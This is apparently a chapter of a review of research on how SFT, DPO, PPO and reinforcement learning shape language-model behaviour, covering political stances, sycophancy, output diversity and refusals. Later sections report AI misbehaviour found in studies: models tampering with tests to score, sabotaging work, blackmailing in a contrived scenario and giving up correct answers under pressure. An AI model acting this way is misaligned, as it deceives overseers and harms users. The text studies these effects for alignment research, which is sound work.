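Chatbots allow a better test than Bleeding Edge of what happens to habits that the preferences don't cover, because chatbots have many such habits. For example, a model may have learned to take sides on immigration during instruction tuning, but people who compare two answers mostly judge whether the answers are helpful and accurate. Researchers can ask the model about immigration before and after each stage of training.

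### Political stances during instruction tuning

Bhatia and colleagues did this for 11 topics, including abortion, climate change and the death penalty. They selected 550 questions, 50 per topic, from 8,100 prompts written by people in 75 countries, choosing questions that call for a judgment rather than a fact. They put these questions to the model at regular points during training, and GPT-4o judged the stance of each answer. Two of the researchers checked 100 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 92% of them.

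They recorded the size of each change and its drift time, which is the share of a training stage that passes before a stance nears its highest or lowest point. A drift time of 0.5 means the stance took half the stage to get there.

They fine-tuned four Llama and Qwen base models on either of two public datasets. WildChat supplied about 256,000 examples from real conversations with GPT-3.5, and Alpaca supplied about 47,000 tasks with answers generated by an earlier OpenAI model. Training on WildChat raised Llama-3-3B's probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.38. The drift time was 0.09, the point at which the researchers saved their first version of the model, after about 64,000 examples, so the change may have been even faster than they could measure. In two of the other models, WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer on immigration by 0.36 and 0.31.

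Alpaca, by contrast, raised Llama-3-3B's neutrality on immigration by only 0.01 and its support by 0.15. Bhatia and colleagues think models learned neutrality from WildChat because GPT-3.5 often declined to take a position in that dataset's conversations.

### Small changes with ordinary preference data

The researchers then trained the fine-tuned models on UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 61,000 preference pairs. They compared PPO, DPO and SimPO, a variant of DPO that doesn't compare the model's probabilities with those of the starting policy. The table gives the change in the probability of a supportive answer, with the change for neutral answers in parentheses.

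| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +0.05 (−0.05) | +0.07 (−0.13) | +0.11 (−0.10) |
| Immigration | +0.11 (−0.10) | +0.02 (−0.12) | +0.18 (−0.17) |
| Climate change | +0.20 (−0.18) | +0.01 (−0.10) | +0.27 (−0.24) |

Bhatia and colleagues conclude that standard preference optimization rarely changes the values a model learned from supervised fine-tuning. They found similar results with HH-RLHF, another widely used preference dataset.

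"Rarely" seems too strong for some of these numbers. Support for action on climate change rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO, which is more than Alpaca changed the Llama model's stance on immigration. Neutral answers became less common in all nine cases. On immigration, SimPO reduced neutrality by 0.17, nearly half the increase from WildChat. With only 50 questions per topic, a change of 0.05 could be noise, but nine changes in the same direction probably aren't. Preference optimization seems to have made the models take sides somewhat more often, without changing which side they favored.

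The researchers attribute the small changes to the similar stances of the preferred and rejected answers, which often differed only in style or tone.

### Pairs that disagree about values

To test this explanation, Bhatia and colleagues made pairs that did differ in values. For each of 9,453 prompts, they had another model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, write one answer supporting a position and one opposing it. In one version of the data the supportive answer was always preferred, and in the other it was always rejected.

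The table shows how much the preferred stance rose in Llama-3-3B after SFT on WildChat.

| Method | Preferred stance | Immigration | Abortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Support | 0.00 | −0.01 |
| PPO | Oppose | +0.08 | +0.01 |
| DPO | Support | +0.53 | +0.84 |
| DPO | Oppose | +0.46 | +0.90 |
| SimPO | Support | +0.15 | +0.43 |
| SimPO | Oppose | +0.02 | 0.00 |

DPO changed stances dramatically, so the small changes with UltraFeedback can't be due to DPO being unable to change them. SimPO strengthened support, which was already fairly common, but had almost no effect on opposition. PPO hardly changed support or opposition.

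According to the paper's main text, DPO amplifies a stance the model already favors but only partly installs the opposite one, which doesn't become dominant. The figures above, which come from the appendix, suggest otherwise. Suppose the model began with 35% support for immigration, 62% neutral answers and 3% opposition. The changes measured when opposition was preferred would leave it with 29% support, 22% neutral answers and 49% opposition. Opposition would end up as the most common stance as long as support started above about 14%. On abortion, DPO raised opposition slightly more than support. The claim of partial change fits Qwen3-4B better, since DPO raised that model's support for immigration by 0.56 but its opposition by only 0.16.

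Bhatia and colleagues attribute PPO's stability to its KL anchor, and they found that weakening the anchor allowed larger changes. But the learning rate probably contributed too. They ran DPO at 1 × 10⁻⁵ and both PPO and SimPO at 5 × 10⁻⁷, one-twentieth as high. These are common settings for each method, so the comparison is more informative about ordinary practice than about the algorithms themselves.

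PPO also moved stances much more when the model had learned from Alpaca instead of WildChat. When opposition was the preferred stance, PPO increased it on all 11 topics, by 0.16 to 0.54. On eight of them, including immigration, the increase was larger than under DPO. The appendix prints the same changes for Llama-3-3B and Qwen3-4B, so the numbers for one of them are almost certainly a mistake. Even so, the results show that PPO doesn't always preserve the stances a model learns in SFT.

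The starting policies may partly explain the contrast. PPO can reinforce an opposing answer only when the model writes one, and models trained on WildChat seldom did. The Alpaca model probably wrote them more often, since its average probability of opposing immigration must have been at least 0.13 for DPO to later lower it by that much when support was preferred. But the rarity of opposing answers can't be the whole explanation, because PPO also failed to increase support in the WildChat model, where support wasn't rare.

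The paper's account of β is also puzzling. For PPO, a smaller β allowed larger changes. For DPO, the main text describes smaller changes with a smaller β, because the model "adheres more closely to the reference policy". In the usual derivation, a smaller β lets the model move further from the reference policy under both methods. A short DPO run could still produce smaller changes with a smaller β, because DPO's initial gradient is proportional to β. But the researchers trained with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each update and so cancels much of this effect. The main text may have the direction reversed.

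### Why balanced preferences leave a slant in place

A developer who finds an unwanted slant after SFT may try to remove it with more training. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested how well this works using 200 multiple-choice survey questions that most Democrats in the United States answer one way and most Republicans another. They used SFT to train 11 copies of Llama-3.1-8B on mixtures that ranged from entirely Republican to entirely Democratic answers. Among the models' answers that matched either party's majority, the Democratic share ranged from 0% to 99% across the 11 models.

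Each model then received further training on the same range of mixtures. A second round of SFT could erase any initial slant. All 11 models reached an even split when between 40% and 60% of the new answers were Democratic. DPO preserved much more of the slant. When half of the pairs favored each party, the models stayed close to where they had started, and an extreme model returned to an even split only when a clear majority of pairs favored the other party.

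A balanced preference dataset can preserve a strong slant because DPO trains a model to change its odds relative to the starting policy. Suppose a model gives the Democratic answer 90% of the time. If the preference pairs favor each side equally often, DPO's loss is lowest when the odds don't change, so the model stays at 90%. SFT on an even mixture of answers would pull it toward 50%, because SFT trains the model to match the proportions in the data.

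GRPO was less predictable. After SFT, it usually restored an even split about as well as DPO, but for some slanted models no mixture of answers was enough. Using both DPO and GRPO after SFT made the slant even harder to remove. Liu and colleagues point out that GRPO gets little training signal when a model picks the same answer almost every time.

The original slant could also affect a model after its answers had changed. Liu and colleagues compared models that all favored Democratic answers after two stages of training. When prompted to ignore their earlier instructions and choose the Republican answer, models that had been neutral after SFT switched to it on 39% of questions, compared with 14% for models that had already favored Democratic answers after SFT.

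SFT had made some models Republican, and later training had made them Democratic. This prompt changed their stance on only 2% of questions, but their new stance was easier to remove by retraining. After further fine-tuning on Republican answers, they switched back on 37% of questions, while models that had always been Democratic switched on 26%. After three stages of training, the gap was wider, at 83% against 28%. The reversed models seem to have kept some of their original stance, which a test of their final answers alone would have missed.

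These experiments used multiple-choice questions, and the training data covered the same issues in different words. Ordinary preference data only occasionally touch on politics, so in that respect Bhatia and colleagues' test with UltraFeedback is closer to what developers do, though its models were smaller and its preference data older than those in use today.

### Changes that individual pairs don't reveal

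Preference training can change a model's behavior in some respect even when the preferred and rejected answers look alike in that respect. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) reports a clear example involving sycophantic agreement, in which a model gives up a correct answer because the user objects. The researchers asked 1,000 factual questions that all the models answered correctly, then challenged each answer with 11 different objections, such as "Are you sure?"

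OLMo 3 7B, an open model whose developers have released versions from each stage of training, gave up its correct answer 12% of the time after SFT. The rate rose to 32% after preference optimization with DPO and stayed about the same through the reinforcement learning that followed.

Almost none of the preference data resembles this habit. Only 4% of the examples are conversations with more than one turn, and a search found just 11 in which the user corrects a fact. None of these shows the model wrongly giving in. Another model rated how much each answer endorsed the user's position, and found agreement in 5.9% of preferred answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. By that measure, the data should have made the model very slightly less agreeable.

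The cause was which models wrote the answers. In about half the pairs, the preferred answer came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The larger model writes better answers, but it is also 22.5 times as likely to give in to a user who objects. DPO trains a model to favor Qwen3-32B's answers over Qwen3-0.6B's, and the model apparently also picks up traits that no single answer displays. When Blank and colleagues swapped the labels so that the small model's answers were preferred, sycophantic agreement fell to 0.6%.

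When the training was repeated with 15 pairs of models, the logarithm of the ratio between the paired models' rates of sycophantic agreement accounted for 76% of the variation in the trained model's rate. SFT on the preferred answers alone produced less than half the increase that DPO did, so the contrast between the two models mattered more than the preferred model's own behavior.

Another open model, Tülu 3, became slightly less sycophantic after DPO. Its developers had GPT-4-class judges choose between answers from a large pool of models, which makes it less likely that one model's behavior dominates the preferred answers. When Blank and colleagues rebuilt the preference data with Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-0.6B, Tülu 3's sycophantic agreement more than doubled as well. Whether a behavior survives preference optimization can therefore depend on which models wrote the answers, even with the same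 prompts and algorithm.

This weakens Bhatia and colleagues' explanation but doesn't refute it. They compared the positions that answers took, but a hidden difference between the models that wrote those answers could still shift a trained model's stance. The modest drop in neutrality under all three methods might be an example of this, though nobody has tested it.

Results for other traits are mixed. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) examined how Olmo 3 models choose between risky options and found no systematic change from either DPO or the later reinforcement learning. *RoleConflictBench* (2025) used dilemmas in which a person's social roles conflict. In family dilemmas, OLMo 2 prioritized benevolence, or care for people close to oneself, 37% of the time as a base model, 64% after SFT and 83% after all its training. SFT made the larger difference, but the later stages added another 19 percentage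 points.

### Gemini without the later stages

The experiments described so far used small open models. In a 2026 research update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar test on much larger ones. They applied SFT with the Gemini data to versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash that had only been pretrained. They then compared these models with the production versions, which had also gone through reinforcement learning and any other later stages.

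The comparison had four parts. In written dilemmas, another model judged how often Gemini made the wrong decision and how often it recognized that it was in a test. On requests for help, the team counted harmful answers and refusals of harmless requests that looked dangerous. In a programming task, Gemini had to speed up an algorithm, and the team measured how often it cheated on the timing test. The team also ran both versions on 50,000 anonymized prompts from users of Google's AI Studio and searched the answers for several kinds of unwanted behavior.

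The SFT-only and production models got "remarkably similar" results on these tests. The team had expected reinforcement learning to matter more. They concluded that pretraining and SFT together cause most of the safety-relevant properties they measured in Gemini, and they now plan to work on SFT data to improve safety.

They limited this claim to current Gemini models and warned that it may not hold for other families or future versions. Many of the unwanted behaviors flagged in the user prompts were probably false alarms, which would make any two models look more alike. The comparison also can't separate the effects of SFT from those of pretraining, since both versions share the same pretrained model.

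One reader of Google DeepMind's post suggested that Gemini's safety training by reinforcement learning may be weak, in which case the result would be little evidence of what stronger training could do. The reader also thought the tests might miss the properties that reinforcement learning changes most. Another reader asked how broadly the team used the term SFT, which could include training a model to imitate answers it gave under special instructions.

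The result is evidence that the measured SFT behaviors survive later training, but it doesn't show that they would survive training that targeted them. Bhatia and colleagues' models also looked stable until the preference data contained a clear difference in values.

After tests of Claude 4 exposed several safety problems, including harmful actions in simulated workplaces, Anthropic revised its safety training. It changed the training data, the reinforcement learning environments and the rewards, and reports that its models have been substantially better aligned since Claude Opus 4.5. Because Anthropic made these changes together, the improvement can't be traced to any one stage.

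### Inherited traits

A follow-up post from Google DeepMind describes why deleting the SFT examples that show an unwanted behavior often fails to remove it. The team studied three traits of Gemini after SFT. The model expressed distress when users repeatedly told it that it was wrong, doubted that the year was 2026, and sometimes resorted to blackmail in a contrived scenario designed to elicit it.

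The team trained the pretrained version of Gemini 3 Flash (the student) on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's SFT data, changing only the model that had written the answers (the teacher). The student doubted the date and used blackmail when trained on answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, but largely did neither when trained on Olmo's original answers. Tests with Kimi K2.5 and GLM 5.1 as teachers gave further evidence that a student's behavior on these two traits tends to follow its teacher's. Distress hardly depended on the teacher, but fell when the team replaced Gemini's usual prompts with Olmo's.

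The team then looked for the examples responsible. In 734 of the 10,000 prompts, one of the answers mentioned a date. When the team replaced Gemini's answers to those prompts with Olmo's, the doubts about the date disappeared, but when they deleted the prompts instead, the doubts remained. The team found the same pattern for blackmail with 540 prompts that led to role-play. They suspect that Gemini's readiness to play a role makes it more likely to go along with the blackmail scenario.

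Deleting examples removes evidence of the unwanted behavior but doesn't show the student what to do instead. Gemini's other answers may contain milder signs of the same trait, or may fit an overall character that includes it. The student then learns a behavior close to the one the team tried to remove. Replacing the examples with another teacher's answers seems to work because those answers show the student how to behave differently in the same situations.

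A very small amount of data can also introduce a trait. The team started with Olmo's answers and replaced them with Gemini's on 89 prompts that at least one of the models had refused. Blackmail became more common, although Gemini's answers made up less than 1% of the data and had no obvious connection to blackmail.

Subliminal learning, one known explanation for such transfer, requires the teacher and the student to start from the same initial weights. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash don't, so subliminal learning can't explain these results. The team also considered whether Olmo's low rate of blackmail reflected a lack of skill. Olmo almost never noticed that it had the opportunity, so the low rate is weak evidence of what it would do if it noticed.

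### Reinforcement learning in the teacher

Even when SFT sets a student model's behavior, that behavior may have come from the teacher's reinforcement learning. Gemini 3.1 Pro had gone through reinforcement learning before it wrote the student's answers. Google DeepMind doesn't disclose which models wrote the data for its original comparison, but the follow-up recommends using reinforcement learning to give a teacher a desired behavior, which later models can then acquire more easily through SFT.

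Open models are already commonly fine-tuned on answers from models that have been through reinforcement learning. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) notes that the SFT data for Olmo 3's reasoning models came from QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Both had been through reinforcement learning. Olmo 3's Instruct version starts from the reasoning model after SFT and trains on more answers, some from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. WildChat's answers also came from GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback, so when SFT on WildChat made Llama-3-3B more neutral, it may have passed on an effect of GPT-3.5's preference optimization.

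If the Gemini data also came from such teachers, the SFT-only model could match the production model because reinforcement learning shaped the behavior in an earlier model and SFT then copied it. Further training of a similar kind would have little left to change. Cheating on the timing test could plausibly have arisen this way, since developers usually attribute that sort of behavior to reinforcement learning. To test this, the team would need an SFT-only model trained on demonstrations from people, or from a teacher trained without reinforcement learning.

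Models may inherit a slant even from demonstrations with everything political or moral removed. Liu and colleagues used models with a slant to answer sets of 5,000 ordinary questions, including school mathematics problems, and trained smaller student models on the answers. The students acquired some of their teacher's slant in every combination of teacher, subject and student tested, even when the teacher and student came from different model families.

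This matters for researchers who want to study preference optimization from a neutral starting point. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) used its own SFT data because existing SFT might already have shifted a model's values. The researchers sampled 50,000 public examples, had a model remove any relevant to at least one of 66 values, and trained on 19,748 of the rest. This sensible precaution removes explicit lessons about values, but the remaining answers may still carry the habits of the models that wrote them.

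## What does preference optimization wear away in language models?

Bhatia and colleagues found that ordinary preference data hardly changed the political stances that models had learned in SFT, but other behaviors have been less durable. Later training can narrow the range of a model's answers, and it sometimes weakens the refusals it was meant to strengthen. Practice can protect or restore a forgotten behavior, but it does much less for a behavior that training has penalized, because the same reward will remove it again.

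### Less varied answers

Early evidence of lost variety came from models that summarize text. In *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023), Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues compared SFT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the classic method in which PPO optimizes a reward model's score. They trained LLaMA models with 7 billion weights to summarize Reddit posts, using a KL anchor with β = 0.05. They sampled 16 summaries of each of 500 posts and measured how much the summaries differed in wording and in meaning. After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike on both measures. Summaries of different posts also became slightly more alike, so the model seems to have drifted toward a single style.

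RLHF also improved summaries, as judged by GPT-4, and instruction-following models trained with RLHF handled multi-step instructions unlike those in their training data better than SFT models did. Kirk and colleagues found no meaningful loss of variety in the instruction-following models, though their measures were designed for short texts and may have missed it. Strengthening the anchor made the summaries worse and even less varied. This is hard to reconcile with the anchored optimum, which gets closer to the SFT model as β rises.

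To see which behaviors survive reinforcement learning, researchers need to know what a model learned beforehand. In *Echo Chamber*, Zhao, Pehlevan and colleagues (2025) therefore trained small models from scratch on mathematical text and up to three sets of solved problems, each with a recognizable format. The solutions in TinyGSM and OpenMathInstruct1 are written in two different styles of computer code, while those in OpenMathInstruct2 are in words. The researchers then ran PPO on school-level word problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

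A model with 150 million weights, trained on all three sets, switched almost entirely to TinyGSM's format within one pass through the problems. Its accuracy rose most during the switch. But pass@64, the chance that at least one of 64 attempts succeeds, fell slightly toward the end of training.

The winner was usually the format in which the model had been most accurate, though there were exceptions. In one run without OpenMathInstruct2, 62% of the initial answers used OpenMathInstruct1's format and 28% used TinyGSM's, and TinyGSM still won. When Zhao and colleagues doubled the amount of OpenMathInstruct1 in pretraining, the initial proportions were similar and TinyGSM answers were more accurate, but OpenMathInstruct1 won and overall accuracy dropped. A larger model, with a billion weights, settled on explanations in words, although this had been its rarest format and TinyGSM had been more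 accurate. Zhao and colleagues think the larger model had more capacity to learn to solve problems in words. If so, the winner depends partly on how well a model can learn to use a format, which can't be judged from its first answers.

The reward didn't require any format to take over so completely. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, point out that when training is anchored to the original model, the optimal policy keeps equally rewarded answers in their original proportions. Suppose a model uses one format 62% of the time and gets 10% of those answers right, and uses another 28% of the time and gets 30% right. Correct answers in the two formats make up 6.2% and 8.4% of all its answers. With a weak anchor, the optimal policy would give almost no wrong answers and use the second format about 58% of the time, not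 100%.

Policy gradient tends to favor whichever successful method is already more common, which probably explains the rest of the takeover. When Zhao and colleagues made the anchor ten times as strong, some answers in words survived, first-attempt accuracy was about the same and pass@64 stayed level. The optimal policy would produce almost no wrong answers and the same mix of formats at both strengths, so the stronger anchor probably helped by slowing the takeover.

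Training therefore mostly removed formats that earned less reward on average. But in the run where the more accurate format lost, sharpening alone seems to have removed a behavior that the reward favored.

### How much of the loss comes from imitation

Kirk and colleagues measured variety from the SFT model onward, so they couldn't see what SFT had removed. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* starts from the base model. It samples 16 answers per prompt from each released stage of Olmo 3 7B, on 15 tasks from arithmetic to story writing, and measures how much the answers differ in meaning. It compares the Think version, which had two teachers, with the Instruct version, which builds on Think's SFT model and had more teachers. The RL-Zero versions went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The table gives each change as a percentage of the base model's variety.

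| Version | After SFT | Change from DPO | Change from reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38% |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34% |
| RL-Zero | No SFT | No DPO | −7 | 93% |

Most of the loss of variety came from imitation, and DPO removed much more from the model that had more variety left. Reinforcement learning made little difference on average, though on school-level word problems it reduced the Instruct model's variety by an amount equal to 37% of the base model's. Making the Think model answer without writing out its reasoning didn't bring the variety back, so the loss isn't just an effect of the reasoning format.

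A model's outputs can become more alike in meaning even as their wording becomes more varied. In story writing, a measure of varied wording rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the final Think model, while a measure of varied meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Someone reading several of the final model's stories might not notice from the vocabulary how alike they were.

Less variety may simply mean fewer mistakes. A base model that gives eight wrong answers to an arithmetic problem looks more varied than a trained model that gives none. To test this, the researchers measured variety among correct answers only. Less than 10% of the loss of variety remained on HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 57–64% on mathematics and 83% on IFEval, which checks whether answers obey instructions such as a word limit. Fewer mistakes therefore explain nearly all of the loss on HumanEval but little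 of it on IFEval. The test can't separate lost variety from fewer mistakes in stories or questions about values, where no answer is simply correct. Variety fell by 78% in the Think model on prompts about contested values, but judges preferred the trained models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time.

The remaining loss reduces the benefit of sampling several answers. Taking the most frequent of 16 answers to each school-level word problem raised the base model's accuracy by 24 points but the Think model's by only 0.4, partly because the Think model was already right 93% of the time and partly because its answers were nearly identical.

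If the objective itself favors narrowing, developers need to change the objective. GX-Chen and colleagues do this by adjusting the rewards of all answers above a quality threshold. Each good answer y gets the reward

R(z) + β · ( ln π₀(z) − ln π₀(y) ),

where z is the good answer that the starting policy finds most likely. Suppose two correct answers have starting probabilities of 30% and 10%. At β = 0.1, the rarer one earns an extra 0.1 · ln 3, or 0.11, which is just enough to make the two equally likely at the optimum. In their experiments on language models, and on models that design molecules, this improved both quality and variety.

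*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the current probability of the outcome. A success that occurs 10% of the time then counts three times as much as one that occurs 30% of the time, which cancels the advantage of more common outcomes. The anchor is no longer needed to prevent collapse and can serve only its original purpose of keeping the model near its starting policy.

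### Abilities that training doesn't practice

OpenAI found a different kind of loss with InstructGPT in 2022. People preferred the model's answers after RLHF, but its scores fell on some public tests, including reading comprehension and translation. Developers call this drop the alignment tax. It looks like forgetting, because the preference prompts seldom included these tasks and the reward did not penalize doing them well.

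OpenAI's remedy was to mix ordinary pretraining text into PPO. The objective became

average reward − β · KL + γ · average of ln π(x),

where x is a passage from the pretraining data and γ sets how much the passage counts. Suppose an update that improves chat answers also lowers the probability of the next word in a French news article from 50% to 40%. The logarithm falls by 0.22, and the new term pushes the probability back up. The KL penalty can't do this, because it applies only to the model's answers to the preference prompts. The new term is a form of replay.

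The survey *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls the reduction in the alignment tax substantial. OpenAI also tried a much stronger KL penalty, but it didn't repair the losses. This fits the robot results, where an anchor didn't protect skills in situations the robot never visited.

Later developers of reasoning models often used neither remedy. Olmo 3's reinforcement learning, for example, rewards answers that a program can check and has no KL penalty. The RL-Zero models, also trained without the penalty, kept nearly all the base model's variety in story writing, and judges preferred their stories about half the time. Korbak and colleagues had warned in 2022 that the standard objective leads to collapse without such a penalty, but training that mostly rewarded other things seems to have left the models' story writing almost unchanged. Zhao and colleagues also found that their small models performed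 similarly without the penalty.

The models might still collapse with longer training, since the warning was about the optimum and these runs stopped well before it. But the game agents needed an anchor long before they reached an optimum, so early stopping doesn't fully explain why these runs didn't collapse. Learning from the model's own answers probably helps, as it did in *Retaining by Doing* and *RL's Razor*.

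Training on one task can even improve performance on related ones. After Zhao and colleagues trained a billion-parameter model only on school-level word problems, its accuracy on harder competition mathematics rose from 33.4% to 43.8%. Its first-attempt accuracy barely changed on problems from AIME, a still harder competition.

The evidence on refusals is encouraging but limited. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards improved reasoning without weakening safety, and offers a theoretical explanation. This is plausible for mathematics, because a model earns the same reward for solving an equation whether or not it would refuse to explain how to make a weapon. The reward therefore doesn't favor losing the refusal, and training could weaken it only by changing weights that the model uses for both mathematics and refusals.

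The argument doesn't extend to tasks in which refusing lowers the reward. Suppose a model that operates a computer refuses 90% of one kind of risky request, and completing the request earns one more point than refusing. At β = 0.1, the odds formula gives an optimal refusal rate of 0.04%. Training would therefore remove nearly all of these refusals, and replaying chat examples would only partly offset the continuing reward for completing the requests. Developers would need to reward refusing such requests or remove them from the training tasks.

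### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

DPO can make the preferred answer less likely, because it constrains only the ratio between the probabilities of the two answers in a pair. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment* and show that the lost probability can go to answers with the opposite meaning.

This happens because of how a language model scores words. The network turns the text so far into a list of numbers, called a hidden state. It then compares this list with a similar one for each possible next word, and a closer match gives the word a higher score. When DPO trains a model to favor "No" over "Never", it moves the hidden state in the direction that leads from "Never" to "No". Because the two words have a lot in common, that direction contains little of what makes "No" negative and may even point toward "Yes".

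For example, suppose each word's list contains a single number for how affirmative the word is, with −2 for "Never", −1 for "No" and +1 for "Yes". "No" minus "Never" is +1, so training raises the hidden state. Every increase of 1 in the hidden state adds each word's number to its score.

| Increase in hidden state | No | Never | Yes | Ratio of No to Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 5% | 5% | 18 |
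| 1 | 70% | 1.4% | 29% | 49 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.2% | 75% | 133 |

After DPO training, the model usually answers "Yes", even though it was trained to prefer "No" to "Never". "No" is now 133 times as likely as "Never", up from 18 times, which is an improvement by DPO's measure.

DPO can also make the preferred answer less likely in real models. Razin and colleagues trained models on one prompt at a time, each a question about whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B, a small open model, to prefer "No" to "Never", the average probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" was among the words that gained most. This displacement was sometimes harmless. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Yes" to "No", the probability of "Yes" fell from 99% to 3%, but much of the lost probability went to "yes" with different capitals or spacing.

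For longer answers, the researchers derived a score that predicts the problem from the hidden states. Let H⁺ be the sum of the hidden states for the preferred answer and H⁻ the same for the rejected one. The score is

⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²,

where the first term is high when the two sums point the same way and the second is the squared length of H⁺. They trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, the preference data that Bhatia and colleagues also used. Groups with higher scores produced larger falls in the preferred answers' probability, in exactly the predicted order. Counting how many characters differed between the two answers didn't predict the falls.

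### How training to refuse reduced refusals

Razin and colleagues then tried to make two chat models refuse more unsafe requests. For each request, the model wrote two answers, and the researchers marked a refusal as preferred over a harmful answer. If both or neither were refusals, a reward model picked the preferred answer. The models already refused often, so both answers were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs.

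After DPO, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the unsafe requests used in training fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma-2B-IT's fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. The drops were similar on requests held out of training. The data contained only unsafe requests, so a trade-off between refusal and helpfulness doesn't explain the drops.

Training reduced refusals by accident. This doesn't look like forgetting, since the training data included refusals throughout. Training on each pair of refusals lowered the probability of the rejected one, and the preferred one was so similar that its probability fell too. Refusals also fell when the researchers trained only on pairs of harmful answers, so the rejected refusals can't be the whole explanation. Replaying more pairs of the same kind would probably have reduced refusals further.

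Three changes prevented the drop. The first added an SFT term to the DPO loss, as several DPO variants already do, to directly raise the preferred answer's probability. The second kept only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores, which worked better and raised refusals above their starting rate. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but beyond that refusals fell again. The third replaced the models' own answers with human-labeled answers from a varied set of models.

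The filter mostly removed pairs in which both answers were of the same type. This suggests a simpler rule for safety data, which is to pair refusals with harmful answers rather than with other refusals. Adding a KL penalty on fresh samples, as Song and colleagues did, may also help.

Displacement must often be harmless, since Razin and colleagues note that developers have used DPO successfully to improve instruction following. Refusals are unusually vulnerable because the answers that the network represents as most similar to a refusal can include one that complies. The experiments also used small models and a narrow dataset, whereas developers usually mix safety data with many other kinds of data.

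### When the reward works against honesty

Reward models learn from people's choices, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them to one that is right. Even a slight preference can make a model agree much more often. Suppose agreeing with a mistaken user earns 0.1 more reward than correcting them, and the SFT model agrees 10% of the time. At β = 0.05, the value that Kirk and colleagues used, the optimal policy agrees 45% of the time. At β = 0.01, it agrees 99.96% of the time. GX-Chen and colleagues describe β = 0.001 as common, and at that value the 0.1 gap multiplies the odds of agreeing by more than 10⁴³.

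DPO likewise made OLMo 3 less likely to stand by a correct answer, and swapping the preferred and rejected answers prevented this.

Preference optimization can wear away conciseness in a similar way. Kirk and colleagues noticed that RLHF models tended to write longer answers than other models. If raters slightly favor thorough answers, a reward model can learn to reward length itself, so answers in the concise style of the demonstrations score lower. Adding concise examples to SFT won't remove that pressure, but subtracting the estimated effect of length from the reward could.

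An anchor gives limited protection when the reward model makes rare but very large mistakes. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) analyzes what happens when a reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that extreme errors are much more common than in a bell curve. Suppose the starting policy gives a nonsensical answer one time in a million, and the reward model overrates that answer by 100 points. Giving it 1% of the time raises the average reward by 1 but the KL divergence by only 0.08. At β = 0.1, the penalty is less than a hundredth of the gain. A policy can therefore earn a very high reward and stay close to its starting point by this measure, yet be no more useful than before. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested seemed to have lighter tails, so the danger may lie more with other sources of reward.

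On programming tasks, a model may also be able to score without doing the work by tampering with the tests. In November 2025 Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, a study of this behavior on real tasks from Anthropic's own training. The researchers gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks where such cheating was possible. The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious requests in evaluations unrelated to the rewarded tasks.

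RLHF on ordinary chat prompts then made the model behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when working as an agent. This looks like a coverage problem, since the corrective training seldom included the situations where the bad behavior appeared. More varied safety training helped, as did preventing the cheating in the first place. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable in these tasks also helped. The model still learned to cheat, but the bad behavior no longer spread to unrelated situations, apparently because the rewarded cheating no longer implied anything about how the model should behave elsewhere.

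Training directly rewarded cheating on the tasks but not the sabotage, so rewards can also create bad habits indirectly. The experiment began with a pretrained model that researchers had taught how to cheat, so it is weak evidence about how fast an instruction-tuned model would lose honest habits. Google DeepMind's comparison also gave little sign that the later stages made Gemini cheat more, though Gemini may have learned the habit from its teachers.

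### Losing the ability to express another view

One experiment separates a change in a model's preferences from a loss of ability. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, used everyday dilemmas with two reasonable answers, such as one favoring the individual and one favoring the group. They trained GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 to favor one side, repeating this for both sides of six such cultural differences. They used SFT on all three models, as well as DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama.

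They gave each model three tests on new dilemmas. In the first, the model just chose an answer. In the second, they described one side's principle in the prompt and told the model to follow it. In the third, they asked the model only which answer fitted the principle, so it could pass without endorsing either side.

With SFT, the models came to take the favored side almost every time within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. They did so even in dilemmas about work and family, which the training had left out. As training continued, they also stopped following instructions to take the other side. In RLHF and DPO, a weaker anchor to the reference model made this failure to follow instructions worse.

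When the models failed to follow a principle, they usually also failed to recognize which answer fitted it. Much less often, they recognized the right answer but didn't give it, as they would have if they were refusing to take the other side. The loss was less complete when the models answered in their own words. Some could still argue for a side that they no longer picked from two options.

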